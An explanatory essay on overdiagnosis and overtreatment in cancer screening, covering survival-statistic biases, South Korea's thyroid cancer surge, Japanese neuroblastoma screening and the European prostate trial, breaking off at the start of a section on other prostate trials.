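# Intervention bias, overdiagnosis and cascades of overtreatment in medicine

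## What overdiagnosis, overtreatment and intervention bias are

Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused the person symptoms or death. Overtreatment is treatment that is expected to do the patient more harm than good, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. Much of the research on overdiagnosis and overtreatment is about cancer screening, which tests people who have no symptoms. *Screening and overdiagnosis* (Bulliard and Chiolero, 2015) points out that doctors can also overdiagnose high blood pressure, diabetes and osteoporosis.

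Low-value care is a wider term that covers every test or treatment with little or no benefit relative to its harm and cost. In *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, Bandovas, Leal and colleagues (2022) reserve the term "medical overuse" for services whose potential harms exceed their potential benefits. Under that definition, a pointless but harmless blood test would be low-value care but not overuse.

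*The case for intervention bias in the practice of medicine* (Foy and Filippone, 2013) defines intervention bias as the bias of physicians and the medical community to intervene, with drugs, tests, procedures or surgery, when not intervening would be a reasonable alternative. The intervention doesn't have to be wrong to fit this definition. Doctors with this bias will often be right in a single case, and doctors without it will sometimes overtreat, so the bias only becomes visible over many decisions, as a pattern of intervening when doing nothing would also be reasonable.

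### Four patients

In *Stumbling onto Cancer*, a physician describes a patient, Mr. Baker, with a mass in his kidney. They decided against surgery. On later CT scans, the mass sometimes seemed slightly larger and sometimes smaller. About a decade later, Mr. Baker died of pneumonia. The autopsy revealed kidney cancer that had never spread beyond the kidney or caused symptoms. He was overdiagnosed, but because nobody operated, he avoided the overtreatment that usually follows.

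Overdiagnosis differs from both a false positive and a misdiagnosis. If a woman has a suspicious mammogram and a biopsy then finds no cancer, the mammogram was a false positive, and the biopsy corrected the error. If a man is told that his mole is a melanoma because a pathologist misread the slide, that is a misdiagnosis, and a second pathologist could correct it. Welch and Black (2010) stress in *Overdiagnosis in Cancer* that an overdiagnosed patient has a tumour that meets the pathological criteria for cancer. A second look would therefore not have corrected the diagnosis of Mr. Baker, an invented patient who was overdiagnosed.

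The last patient has a cold, and her doctor prescribes an antibiotic. The diagnosis is correct and she is ill, but antibiotics don't work against viruses and may give her a rash or diarrhoea. This is overtreatment without overdiagnosis. *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* (Brodersen, 2017) divides overtreatment into treatment of overdiagnosed conditions and treatment that, like this antibiotic, has no beneficial effect according to the best available evidence.

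Researchers still disagree about what counts as overdiagnosis. Louise Davies of the Dartmouth Institute and her colleagues count only cancers that screening has found and a biopsy or operation has confirmed, according to the Lown Institute's *What exactly do we mean by overdiagnosis?* Mr. Baker might not qualify under that definition, since his doctors seem to have found the mass by accident. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a July 2026 review of thyroid cancer, includes disease found in examinations outside screening programmes. The broader definition seems more sensible, because the patient's position is the same however doctors found the disease.

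### Why there is harmless disease to find

The word "cancer" covers tumours that behave very differently. Welch and Black sort them by how fast they progress. Fast tumours soon cause symptoms and death, and slow ones do so after many years. Very slow tumours would eventually cause symptoms, but the patient dies of something else first. Some tumours never progress. They outgrow their blood supply, are contained by the immune system, or shrink. When Japanese doctors offered to leave certain small tumours in infants untreated, the parents of 11 infants accepted, and all 11 tumours regressed.

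Whether a tumour is overdiagnosed depends on how fast it grows, how large it is when detected, and the patient's other risks of dying. Even a fast-growing cancer can be an overdiagnosis if a scan finds it when it is tiny, or if the patient is already near the end of life.

Pathologists can estimate how common symptomless disease is by examining the organs of people who died of other causes. The thyroid and prostate suit this work because they are small enough to slice up completely. In one Finnish series of 101 autopsies, which Welch and Black review, pathologists cut each thyroid every 2.5 millimetres and found papillary carcinoma, the most common thyroid cancer, in 36% of adults. Many of the tumours were smaller than the distance between cuts, and the investigators thought that with thin enough slices they would find one in almost everybody.

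Finland is at the high end. LeClair, Bell and colleagues (2021) pooled 12 study populations, 2,302 people in all, in *Evaluation of Gender Inequity in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis* and found rates of 14.0% in women and 10.8% in men.

How often autopsies find undetected prostate cancer depends mostly on the men's age. In *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023) report a review of 29 autopsy studies covering 8,776 men, in which the share with undetected cancer rose from 5% of men under 30 to 59% of men over 79. The share probably also depends on how thoroughly pathologists examine the gland. In two overlapping Japanese series, they examined only two cross-sections of each gland and found cancer in 12% and 14% of men. In two others, they sliced the gland at 4-millimetre intervals and found cancer in 39% and 43%, though those men were also about 15 years older.

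People who are autopsied are not a representative sample of the living, and both reviews rate the studies lower for this reason, but the sampling error would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Welch and Black compare the size of each reservoir with the lifetime risk of dying of the disease or having it spread to distant organs, which they put at about 4% for the prostate and 0.1% for the thyroid. If doctors found every thyroid cancer in a population where 36% of adults had one, then (36 − 0.1) / 36, or 99.7%, of those diagnoses would be overdiagnoses. For men over 60, with a prostate reservoir of 30% to 70%, the same calculation gives 87% to 94%. Because doctors never find every cancer in the reservoir, these figures show how much overdiagnosis is possible, and the actual amount depends on how hard doctors look.

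Thyroid cancer diagnoses in the United States show that how many cancers doctors find depends on how often they look. LeClair and colleagues found that by 2017 doctors were diagnosing small, localised papillary cancers 4.39 times as often in women as in men. At autopsy, the odds of having a silent one were nearly equal (a ratio of 1.07), and death rates from thyroid cancer were also nearly equal. Women see doctors more often, and doctors have learned to expect thyroid cancer in women. The most dramatic example of diagnoses rising faster than disease is the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea.

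### Why five-year survival misleads

Five-year survival is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. It goes up when patients live longer, but also when doctors diagnose the disease earlier without extending anyone's life.

The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* gives the example of a man with a persistent cough and weight loss who is diagnosed with lung cancer at 67 and dies of it at 70. Five-year survival in a group of men like him is 0%. If screening had found their tumours at 60 and they had still died at 70, five-year survival would be 100%, even though none of them lived longer. They would also have spent ten years as cancer patients instead of three. This distortion of survival statistics is called lead-time bias. The lead time is the seven years by which screening advanced the diagnosis.

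Length bias occurs because screening is more likely to catch slow-growing tumours. Suppose that equal numbers of fast and slow tumours arise every year, and that a test could detect the fast ones for one year before symptoms and the slow ones for four. On any given day there are four detectable slow tumours for every detectable fast one, so a single round of screening finds four times as many slow ones. Patients whose cancer was found by screening will then do better on average than patients diagnosed after symptoms appeared, even if early treatment achieved nothing.

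Overdiagnosis is the extreme form of length bias, and it can raise survival rates without changing when anyone dies. If 400 of 1,000 patients whose symptoms led to a diagnosis of progressive cancer are alive after five years, five-year survival is 40%. Suppose screening then adds 2,000 people with cancers that would never have made them ill, and all of them are alive after five years. Survival rises to 80% (2,400 of 3,000), but 600 people still die within five years. More generally, if S of N patients survive and screening adds n overdiagnosed people, survival becomes (S + n) / (N + n), which approaches 100% as n grows, while the number of deaths stays at N − S.

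The institute calls this a worst case, but the same pattern appears in real statistics. The physician who treated Mr. Baker studied 20 solid tumours with colleagues and found that rising five-year survival was associated with rising incidence but not with falling mortality. *The hidden cost of looking harder for cancer*, an AUA Daily News report of a talk by Welch, compares two cancers for which survival gives the wrong impression of where progress was greater. Ten-year survival for melanoma rose from 50% to nearly 100% between 1971 and 2018, but the death rate did not change. For lung cancer, survival improved only slightly while the death rate halved.

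Differences in survival between stages can mislead in a similar way. Downey (2025), in *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading*, imagines a cancer with 91% five-year survival when doctors find it early and 16% when they find it after it has spread to distant organs. Lead time and overdiagnosis can produce such a gap by themselves, so the gap does not show that more screening would save lives.

Mortality, the number of deaths in a whole population over a given time, avoids these problems because extra diagnoses don't change the number of people being counted. When the American Cancer Society announced in January 2026 that five-year survival had reached 70%, Paul Goldberg objected in The Cancer Letter's *With five-year cancer survival at an all-time high* (2026) that this doesn't necessarily mean people are living longer. He considered age-adjusted mortality the better measure, and it also shows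 progress, having fallen a little every year since 1991.

Many doctors make the same error. The National Cancer Institute describes a survey in which 76% of 412 American doctors said that better five-year survival shows that a test saves lives, and 81% correctly said the same of lower mortality. The doctors were three times more likely to recommend a test based on survival figures than on mortality figures.

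Screening can still work. In the National Lung Screening Trial, a large randomised trial of heavy smokers, 1.3% of those who had CT scans died of lung cancer within about seven years, against 1.7% of those who had chest X-rays. The absolute difference is small, but it is a reduction in deaths, which survival figures could not have established.

### Counting overdiagnosis

A randomised trial can also measure overdiagnosis if researchers keep counting cancers after the screening stops. The screened group will have more diagnosed cancers at first because screening finds them sooner. If all of those cancers would eventually have caused symptoms, the unscreened group should catch up.

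In the mammography trial in Malmö, Sweden, doctors had found 741 breast cancers in the screened group and 591 in the control group after ten years. Over the next 15 years the difference shrank only from 150 to 115. Welch and Black treat those 115 cancers as overdiagnosed. They make up 16% of all cancers in the screened group but 24% of the roughly 477 detected by screening, so published estimates can differ simply because they use different denominators. The share was higher for lung cancer, which most people think of as uniformly deadly. In a Mayo Clinic trial of chest X-rays and sputum tests, 46 of the 90 lung cancers found by screening were never matched by cancers in the control group. The method assumes that doctors examine both groups equally closely after the trial.

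No trial can identify the 115 women. Doctors can identify overdiagnosis in an individual only if the person is never treated and dies of something else, as Mr. Baker did. If a woman has surgery for a small breast cancer and is well 20 years later, either the surgery saved her or the cancer would never have harmed her, and no test can tell her which. She will probably believe the surgery saved her, which is one reason why, as AUA Daily News reports, more diagnoses also produce more people who credit a screening test with saving their lives.

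### The chain from looking to harm

Harm from overdiagnosis comes at the end of a sequence in which doctors look for disease, find something, name it and treat it, and the treatment injures some patients. Welch argues in *Overdiagnosis* that this sequence is hard to interrupt because doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so they treat everybody. Bulliard and Chiolero go further and call it "virtually impossible and often unethical" to leave a detected abnormality uninvestigated and untreated. If they are right, the decision to look for disease matters more than any later decision.

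Deciding whether to run a screening programme or order a test for a particular patient means deciding whether to look for disease. A test may show something nobody was looking for, such as a kidney mass on a scan for back pain. The doctor then has to choose between leaving it alone and ordering another test.

Labelling is partly a matter of convention. Expert committees decide what blood pressure counts as hypertension, pathologists decide which cells count as cancer, and these conventions change. Semsarian and colleagues describe a pathologist who re-read 499 prostate specimens first graded between 1985 and 1995 and gave 66% of them a higher grade than the original. The label can do harm before any treatment begins. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a 2025 review, lists fear, stigma and trouble with life or health insurance as harms.

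Deciding on treatment means judging whether the likely benefit outweighs the harm, and whether to treat now or wait. One way to wait is watchful waiting, which leaves a condition untreated unless symptoms appear. The other is active surveillance, which means scheduled monitoring with fixed triggers for starting curative treatment. Semsarian and colleagues report that about 50% of eligible men with low-risk prostate cancer in the United States go on active surveillance, compared with more than 90% in England and Wales. The repeated testing in active surveillance brings anxiety and physical risk, and surveillance often ends in treatment anyway.

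Bulliard and Chiolero name pressures that push every one of these decisions towards doing more: fear of missing a diagnosis, fear of lawsuits, financial incentives and the patient's need for reassurance. Resisting these pressures is also risky, because many of the cancers that screening finds do need treatment, and at diagnosis doctors cannot tell those patients from the ones who would have been better off not knowing.

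## Telling overdiagnosis from a real rise in disease: thyroid cancer in South Korea

When diagnoses of a cancer rise, either more people are getting it or doctors are finding more of what was always there. A randomised trial can separate the two, but thyroid screening spread through South Korea without one, so researchers had to work from national statistics. They compared diagnoses with deaths, then looked at the size of the extra cancers and how doctors had found them. If the disease were becoming more common, large tumours and tumours that had spread to distant organs should become more common too, and deaths should rise unless treatment improved at the same pace. With overdiagnosis, the extra cancers are small, tests find them in people without symptoms, and deaths stay level.

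### A $30 scan

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't cover the thyroid, but many clinics already owned ultrasound machines and offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50, which patients paid themselves. In The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, Welch explains that although the country has a single public insurer, private doctors and hospitals charge for each service, so the scan was easy to sell and the nodules it found brought in more money from biopsies. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of ten major hospitals where the yearly number of thyroid ultrasounds almost doubled between 2001 and 2004, and the number of ultrasound-guided needle biopsies almost quadrupled.

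Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014) described the result in a short article in the New England Journal of Medicine, *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"*. Diagnoses had risen 15-fold in about two decades, and thyroid cancer had become the most common cancer in the country, but the death rate had not changed. Welch argued, in a quote in MinnPost (2014), that if screening were saving lives, deaths would have fallen, or risen more slowly as the epidemic spread. In principle, screening could have prevented as many deaths as a real epidemic added, but the two would have had to balance year after year while diagnoses multiplied.

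Almost all the patients were treated. According to The ASCO Post, about two thirds had a radical thyroidectomy and need replacement hormone for life. Among more than 15,000 Koreans who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, in which damage to the small glands beside the thyroid upsets the body's control of calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Korean surgeons operated on 116,556 newly diagnosed patients between 2011 and 2013. At those rates, about 12,800 would have developed hypoparathyroidism and 2,300 a paralysed vocal cord.

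### What kind of cancers were they?

A flat death rate suggests overdiagnosis, but doesn't show what the extra cancers were. Park and colleagues reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients, drawn at random from the national cancer registry for 1999, 2005 and 2008. They recorded each tumour's size and stage, and whether it was found through screening or because of symptoms. Between 1999 and 2008, incidence, the number of new diagnoses per 100,000 people per year, rose from 6.4 to 40.7. The table adds up their age-adjusted rates by tumour size.

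| Tumour size | 1999 | 2008 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 mm | 1.2 | 23.9 | 20.1 |
| 10 to 20 mm | 1.6 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| 20 to 30 mm | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 30 mm or more | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Not recorded | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| All | 6.4 | 40.7 | 6.4 |

Tumours under 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase. The incidence of tumours of 30 mm or more that doctors found because of symptoms was 0.97 per 100,000 in both 1999 and 2008. Cancers that had spread to distant organs hardly increased either. An environmental cause of the rise would have had to produce only small tumours.

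Screening accounted for 66.1% of the increase, and another 18.7% came from cancers that the records classed as found through symptoms. Many of the patients in this second group had probably also had a scan that wasn't recorded. The median size of their tumours had shrunk from 20 mm to 9 mm, and Park and colleagues point out that patients and doctors could hardly notice so many lumps of that size.

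The other awkward finding is that most of the increase, 61.6%, came from cancers that had grown just outside the thyroid or reached nearby lymph nodes. Such spread is a bad sign in most cancers, but it is apparently common in thyroid cancers that never make anyone ill, so a rise in it is weak evidence of a more dangerous disease. Five-year survival for South Korean thyroid patients at this stage was 100.1% of that in the general population. Even among tumours under 10 mm, more than a fifth had reached the lymph nodes, both in 1999 and in 2008.

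Comparisons between groups of Koreans also fit overdiagnosis. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that people with high incomes had more screening, more thyroid cancer and more surgical complications, while people with low incomes had the higher death rate. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on lung cancer and stroke, and found that high earners had fewer cases and fewer deaths. The obvious reason high earners had more thyroid cancer is that people paid for the scans themselves, so those with more money were screened more.

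The remaining alternative is a new cause of thyroid cancer. Park and colleagues name ionising radiation as the only confirmed risk factor and found no new source of it in South Korea apart from medical scans and treatments. Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *Recent Changes in the Incidence of Thyroid Cancer in Korea*, are more cautious, mentioning obesity and excess iodine as possible contributors and not ruling out some true increase. There may well have been a true increase, but it would have to be small because there is so little sign of it among large tumours.

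### Where the 90% estimate comes from

In a statement on ecancer, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, estimated that about 90% of thyroid cancers diagnosed in South Korean women in 2003–2007, and about 70% of those in men, were overdiagnosed. The estimate comes from *Worldwide Thyroid-Cancer Epidemic?* (2016), an analysis of 12 countries. *Thyroid-cancer epidemic in Italy* (Dal Maso, Panato and colleagues, 2018) explains the method most fully.

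The method starts from how thyroid cancer varied with age before ultrasound, when doctors found it mainly by feeling the neck. In the Nordic countries in 1958–1967, incidence rose steadily with age, roughly in proportion to the square of age. Since ultrasound arrived, the curve in many countries has become a hump, with a peak in middle age. Incidence among the oldest people has changed little, so the researchers take the observed rate at ages 75 to 84 as correct and work backwards. If R is that rate, the expected rate at a younger age a is:

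expected rate = R × (a / 80)²

Some researchers count every diagnosis above the expected rate as overdiagnosis. Health Imaging reports that thyroid cancer incidence among South Korean women in their fifties rose from about 35 per 100,000 in 1998–2002 to more than 120 in 2003–2007. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate in the oldest women, around age 80, was 30. If incidence rises with the square of age, the expected rate at 55 would be 30 × (55/80)², or about 14. The other 106 of the 120 cases, 88%, would count as overdiagnosed.

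The method works only if the old Nordic curve has the right shape for other countries and later generations. Dal Maso and colleagues checked it against two Italian registries from 1978–1982 and found a similar shape, which supports using the curve for Italy more than for South Korea. If younger people were getting more thyroid cancer than their grandparents did, the method would count their cancers as overdiagnosed. It would also count some cancers that screening had merely found early, especially in the first years of a screening boom. Conversely, if some of the oldest patients were overdiagnosed, R would be too high and the estimate too low. Dal Maso and colleagues chose not to publish uncertainty ranges for their Italian figures because ranges might give a false impression of precision.

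A cruder calculation that doesn't use the Nordic curve gives a similar answer. If the 1999 rate of 6.4 was the true level of disease, then (40.7 − 6.4) / 40.7, or 84%, of the diagnoses in 2008 were excess. This figure covers both sexes and, like the earlier estimate, counts early detection and any true increase as overdiagnosis. Still, only a very large error in either method would bring the figure below half.

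Screening can produce increases on this scale quickly. Health Imaging reports that after the 2011 nuclear accident in Fukushima, Japan, a few months of intensive screening found thyroid cancer in children and adolescents at about 30 times the national average. That is very little time for radiation to cause a tumour. Dal Maso and colleagues mention an American screening programme that, using 1970s methods, raised the number of nodules and cancers found 17-fold.

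### The reversal

In 2014 eight South Korean doctors formed the Physician Coalition for Prevention of Overdiagnosis of Thyroid Cancer. They published an open letter naming ultrasound screening as the likely cause of the epidemic, and the press covered it. Thyroid cancer operations fell by 35% within a year, according to Lit Hub's *How Overdiagnosing Can Go Terribly Wrong*. An expert committee organised by the National Cancer Center then advised against routine thyroid ultrasound for healthy people.

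The registry data show a fall of about the same size over a longer period. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports 116,556 operations in 2011–2013 and 71,874 in 2014–2016, a drop of 38%. Nearly all of the drop came from fewer diagnoses, since the share of diagnosed patients who had surgery within four months fell only from 90.4% to 87.2%. Few took the option of having a small tumour monitored instead.

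Incidence also remained well above its old level after the fall. Choi and colleagues put it at 24.1 per 100,000 in 2005, 74.8 in 2012 and 42.5 in 2015, and found no significant change from then until 2018. (Other studies give different peaks for 2012, such as 63.4 in Oh and colleagues, partly because they use a different standard population to adjust for age.) Among people under 30, incidence never fell significantly. For 2020, *Epidemiology of thyroid cancer in Asia in 2020* gives South Korea a rate of 26.6, still the highest in Asia and four times the world average. Differences in age adjustment could explain much of the gap between 42.5 and 26.6, so it would be risky to treat the gap as another large fall.

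It may have stopped there because anyone who wanted a scan could presumably still buy one after the guidelines changed. Choi and colleagues cite surveys and interviews in which many South Koreans had never heard of thyroid overdiagnosis. Even after researchers explained it, it mattered little to people deciding whether to have a scan.

### Did the doctors' appeal cause the fall?

The coalition probably did not cause the whole reversal. Oh and colleagues found that incidence peaked in 2012 and was already falling in 2013, a year before the public debate. They think new guidelines partly explain the decline. In 2009 the American Thyroid Association recommended further examination only for nodules larger than 1 cm, with exceptions for high-risk patients, and in 2010 Korean guidelines advised against needle biopsy of nodules under 0.5 cm unless there were signs of cancer.

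Biopsy results also suggest that screening was leaving fewer silent cancers to find. The number of cancers diagnosed per 100 needle biopsies fell from 36.5 in 2004 to 25.1 in 2011. It would also have fallen if doctors had started to biopsy nodules that looked less suspicious, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Neither explanation weakens the case for overdiagnosis much. If incidence falls because guidelines tell doctors to leave tiny nodules alone, then incidence depended on how hard doctors were looking for cancer. The fall also began at about the same time in almost every age group, which fits a change in medical practice better than a reduction in some environmental cause. The appeal probably sped up a decline that had already started, as Oh and colleagues also conclude.

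Oh and colleagues' data on deaths are a more serious challenge. In their analysis, the death rate began to fall in 2002 for men and in 2004 for women, so it was not perfectly flat. Cancers that had spread to distant organs began to decline in 2010, and localised and regional cancers in 2012. The researchers suggest that screening may have caught some cancers before they could spread, which would mean it did some good.

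The possible benefit of screening is small next to the number of people treated. Doctors diagnosed 950 thyroid cancers with distant spread in 2008–2010 and 589 in 2014–2016. If screening caused the whole drop, it prevented about 360 such cancers over three years, when surgeons were performing more than 70,000 thyroid operations every three years. Screening is also unlikely to explain a fall in deaths that began in 2002, because the scans had only just become common and thyroid cancer usually takes many years to kill.

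### Did cutting back cost lives?

If some of the scans were saving lives, deaths might have started to rise after 2015, when doctors were finding fewer cancers. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005-2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (2024) examines this using insurance records for 434,228 patients. It measures deaths per 1,000 person-years among people with a thyroid cancer diagnosis, so the rate depends on how many people are diagnosed as well as how many die.

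Suppose 40 of the 40,000 people diagnosed in a peak year die of the disease, which is 1 in 1,000. If doctors then stop finding 15,000 harmless cancers a year and 40 people still die, the death rate among patients rises to 40 in 25,000, or 1.6 in 1,000, even though the number of deaths hasn't changed. Screening creates the opposite illusion, making survival look better by adding harmless cancers to the count. An increase in deaths per patient after 2015 therefore can't show that cutting back on screening was dangerous.

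Deaths in the whole population would be better evidence. The income study found no change in them between 2006 and 2015, and the downward trend reported by Oh and colleagues continues to 2016. These early figures are reassuring, but they end only a year or two after the debate. A missed thyroid cancer could take a decade or more to kill someone, so the figures can't rule out a small, delayed rise in deaths.

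### The United States

Thyroid cancer in the United States followed the same pattern more slowly. Incidence rose from 3.6 per 100,000 in 1973 to 11.6 in 2009, according to MinnPost, and small papillary tumours made up more than 90% of cases. The IARC estimated that 70% to 80% of thyroid cancers in American women were overdiagnosed.

Whether the American rise has reversed depends partly on the period studied. Choi and colleagues show incidence climbing to 16.2 in 2015, with a decline of about 2.8% a year between 2014 and 2018. Michelle Chen of Stanford University and her colleagues used records from 1975 to 2019 that included 91,968 patients, and concluded that incidence has levelled off at its peak, according to HealthDay's *Overdiagnosis of Thyroid Cancer Persists* (2025). The two findings are closer than they seem, since three years of decline at 2.8% would leave the rate at about 15, still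 a third higher than in 2005.

The United States never had a boom in cheap thyroid scans like South Korea's, so it has no single practice to stop. Welch told The ASCO Post that American doctors often find thyroid nodules by chance while scanning the neck for other reasons, such as checking the arteries. Advice against thyroid screening does not prevent these chance findings.

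## Judging whether a screening programme does more good than harm: neuroblastoma and prostate cancer

No controlled study tested South Korea's thyroid scans. In such a study, researchers offer screening to one of two similar groups and compare deaths from the disease in both. Deaths can take decades to accumulate, so researchers also count advanced cancers, which should become rarer if the test catches tumours before they spread. They then weigh any reduction in deaths or advanced cancers against the extra diagnoses in the screened group.

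The counts should include everyone invited, because people who accept screening tend to be healthier than people who refuse it. They should also be absolute numbers, because a relative reduction can make a small benefit sound large. If deaths from the disease fall from 16 to 14 per 1,000 people invited, the relative reduction is 12.5%, but the absolute reduction is 2 deaths per 1,000.

The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises British ministers, asks for evidence from high-quality randomised trials that a screening programme reduces deaths or illness. Its *Screening for neuroblastoma* (2015) applies that standard to a test that Japan gave to most of its babies for almost 20 years without such a trial.

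### A urine test for babies

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of immature nerve cells that mostly affects children under five. Between 75% and 90% of these tumours release breakdown products of adrenaline-like hormones into the urine. A laboratory can measure these products from filter paper blotted on a wet nappy.

Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* lists four reasons why neuroblastoma looked like an ideal target for screening. Children diagnosed before their first birthday do better than older children, and children with early disease do much better than those with advanced disease. The test was simple and cheap, and it supposedly detected nine out of ten cases, though the National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* puts the actual figure between 40% and 80%. The first two reasons don't establish that screening helps. Babies might do better because their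 tumours are milder, in which case finding more of those tumours wouldn't save anyone, and some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment.

Screening for neuroblastoma began in Kyoto in 1973. Survival among the city's patients then rose from 17.1% to 72.2%. In *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, Katanoda (2016) supposes that this rise encouraged paediatricians who had watched many of these children die. Japan extended the programme nationwide in the mid-1980s. In the first three years of nationwide screening, doctors diagnosed 337 infants through the programme, and 97% of them were alive in 1990.

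These were survival figures, so early diagnosis and harmless tumours could have produced them. The Australian state of New South Wales had planned its own programme because of the Japanese results. Testing Treatments describes how an Australian specialist recalculated survival from each child's date of birth instead of the date of diagnosis. The difference between screened and unscreened children disappeared, and the state dropped its plan.

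### Quebec and Germany

In 2002 the New England Journal of Medicine published two controlled but non-randomised studies of neuroblastoma screening. Each compared children in places that offered the test with children in places that didn't.

In Quebec, doctors offered the test at three weeks and again at six months to 476,603 babies born over five years, and 92% took part. Early-stage disease in infants rose to about three times the expected level, while in unscreened Ontario and Minnesota it stayed slightly below the expected level. If screening was catching dangerous tumours early, advanced disease in older children should have fallen. It was 1.52 times the expected level (confidence interval 0.95 to 2.23), so there may have been no change, but there was no sign of a fall. The death rate was 1.11 times Ontario's (0.64 to 1.92), so the Quebec results alone don't rule out a one-third reduction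 in deaths.

The German study was larger, with more than two million children on each side, and tested them at about 12 months. UK NSC gives these rates:

| Per 100,000 children | Screened | Control |
|---|---|---|
| All neuroblastomas | 14.2 | 7.3 |
| Stage 4 (distant spread) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Deaths from neuroblastoma | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Neuroblastoma screening roughly doubled the number of diagnoses but did not change the number of dangerous cases or deaths. The extra diagnoses were few, about 7 per 100,000 children (0.07 per 1,000), but those families got no benefit. Their children had tests and sometimes surgery or chemotherapy, and the National Cancer Institute includes deaths from treatment complications among the harms. Screening also produced about 109 false positives per 100,000 children, roughly 11 for every cancer found, and doctors had to keep testing those children for a long time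 before they could rule out cancer.

There were few deaths, so the figures on advanced disease matter more here. Screening could hardly have saved many lives without reducing advanced disease, and neither study found a reduction.

### Why Japan stopped, and the reply

Japan's health ministry convened a committee in May 2003, and three months later it recommended halting neuroblastoma screening, although the Japanese evidence favoured screening. A study group funded by the ministry had found that deaths from neuroblastoma were 72% lower among children who took part than among other children. But only about 10% of children hadn't taken part, and they may have been more likely to die of any cause. The group planned to check this by comparing deaths from all causes, but Katanoda reports that the ministry would not give the group access to the death certificates.

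Other Japanese researchers kept defending the programme. In 2008 a group led by the surgeon Eiso Hiyama compared children born before screening with children born during it. Hiroshima University's *神経芽腫の遺伝子異常からスクリーニングの有効性を実証* (2008) reports that deaths fell from 5.38 to 2.83 per 100,000 births, while diagnoses rose from 11.56 to 29.80. If screening caused the whole fall, each death averted cost this many extra diagnoses:

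(29.80 − 11.56) / (5.38 − 2.83) ≈ 7

Hiyama's group accepted that some of the tumours would have vanished by themselves, but argued that others turn aggressive if untreated. Their evidence was that Japan had fewer cases in children over two than Germany and North America did, and fewer tumours with a genetic change that marks dangerous disease. They also rejected better treatment as the explanation, since long-term survival in children with advanced disease had barely improved.

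*Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* (Hisashige, 2014) compared screened and unscreened children born in the same period. By age six, about 15 per million screened children had died of neuroblastoma, against 33 per million unscreened children. Hisashige also criticised the foreign studies, because Quebec had used a less accurate laboratory method and the German control areas were mostly in the former East Germany, where doctors may have diagnosed and treated the disease differently.

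Those criticisms are reasonable, but his own result depends on very few deaths. There were 49 among 3.71 million screened children and 17 among 0.60 million unscreened ones. At the screened children's death rate, the unscreened group would have had 8 deaths. The apparent benefit is therefore based on 9 extra deaths among children whose families had passed up a test that most others accepted.

Stopping the programme provided a better test, because if screening had been halving deaths, they should have climbed again after 2003. The National Cancer Institute describes a national analysis covering 1993 to 2014 in which death rates stayed very similar in every age group. Hisashige, however, says that deaths rose after the halt. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma* (Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) reports that diagnoses in infants in Osaka fell from 139 per million in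 2000–2004 to 27.5 in 2005–2009, close to the 27.7 recorded in the late 1970s, before screening. Deaths among all children under 15 stayed at 2.7 per million.

Better treatment could have hidden a rise in deaths after screening ended. Five-year survival in Osaka for children diagnosed at two or older rose from 52% during the screening years to 77% afterwards, which also casts doubt on the claim that treatment had stopped improving. But better treatment could not have hidden a rise in the number of advanced cases, and Ioka and colleagues found no sign of one, so Japan was probably right to stop screening.

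Osaka later tried testing at 18 months, hoping to find more of the dangerous tumours. *Results of mass screening for neuroblastoma in 18-month-old infants* reports 14 neuroblastomas among 142,423 children. Twelve were very low risk and two were high risk.

### Prostate cancer: what the European trial found

The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test measures the level of a prostate protein in a man's blood. Cancer raises the level, but so do infection and the harmless enlargement that comes with age, so the test produces many false alarms. Unlike neuroblastoma screening, PSA screening has been tested in large randomised trials.

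The largest benefit comes from the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC). Researchers in eight countries randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 to be invited for repeated PSA tests or not. After a median follow-up of 23 years, about 1.4% of the men in the screening group had died of prostate cancer, against 1.6% in the control group (Roobol, de Vos and Mansson, 2025, *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*). The relative reduction was 13% and the absolute reduction was 0.22 percentage points.

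The trial's results include the number of men invited, and the number diagnosed, for each death averted. Dividing 1,000 by the number invited gives deaths averted per 1,000 men invited. Multiplying that by the number diagnosed for each death averted gives diagnoses per 1,000 men invited.

| Follow-up | Invited per death averted | Diagnosed per death averted | Deaths averted per 1,000 | Extra diagnoses per 1,000 |
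|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 628 | 18 | 1.6 | 29 |
| 23 years | 456 | 12 | 2.2 | 26 |

The 12 must be extra diagnoses, beyond the number in the control group, rather than all the cancers diagnosed in the screening group. If it covered all of them, only 26 of every 1,000 men would have had a diagnosis in 23 years, and 14 of those 26, more than half, would have died of the disease. Prostate cancer is far less deadly than that. UK NSC (2025) puts the British figures at about 55,000 new cases and 12,000 deaths a year, or more than four cases per death.

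Inviting 1,000 men to screening prevented about two deaths from prostate cancer and gave about 26 men a diagnosis they wouldn't otherwise have had within 23 years. Some of the 26 might have become ill later without screening, so not all were necessarily overdiagnosed. The balance improved between 16 and 23 years because the difference in deaths between the groups grew, while the difference in diagnoses shrank slightly. The benefit is real but its size is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.0 to 3.4 deaths averted per 1,000 men invited.

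### Why the other trials found less

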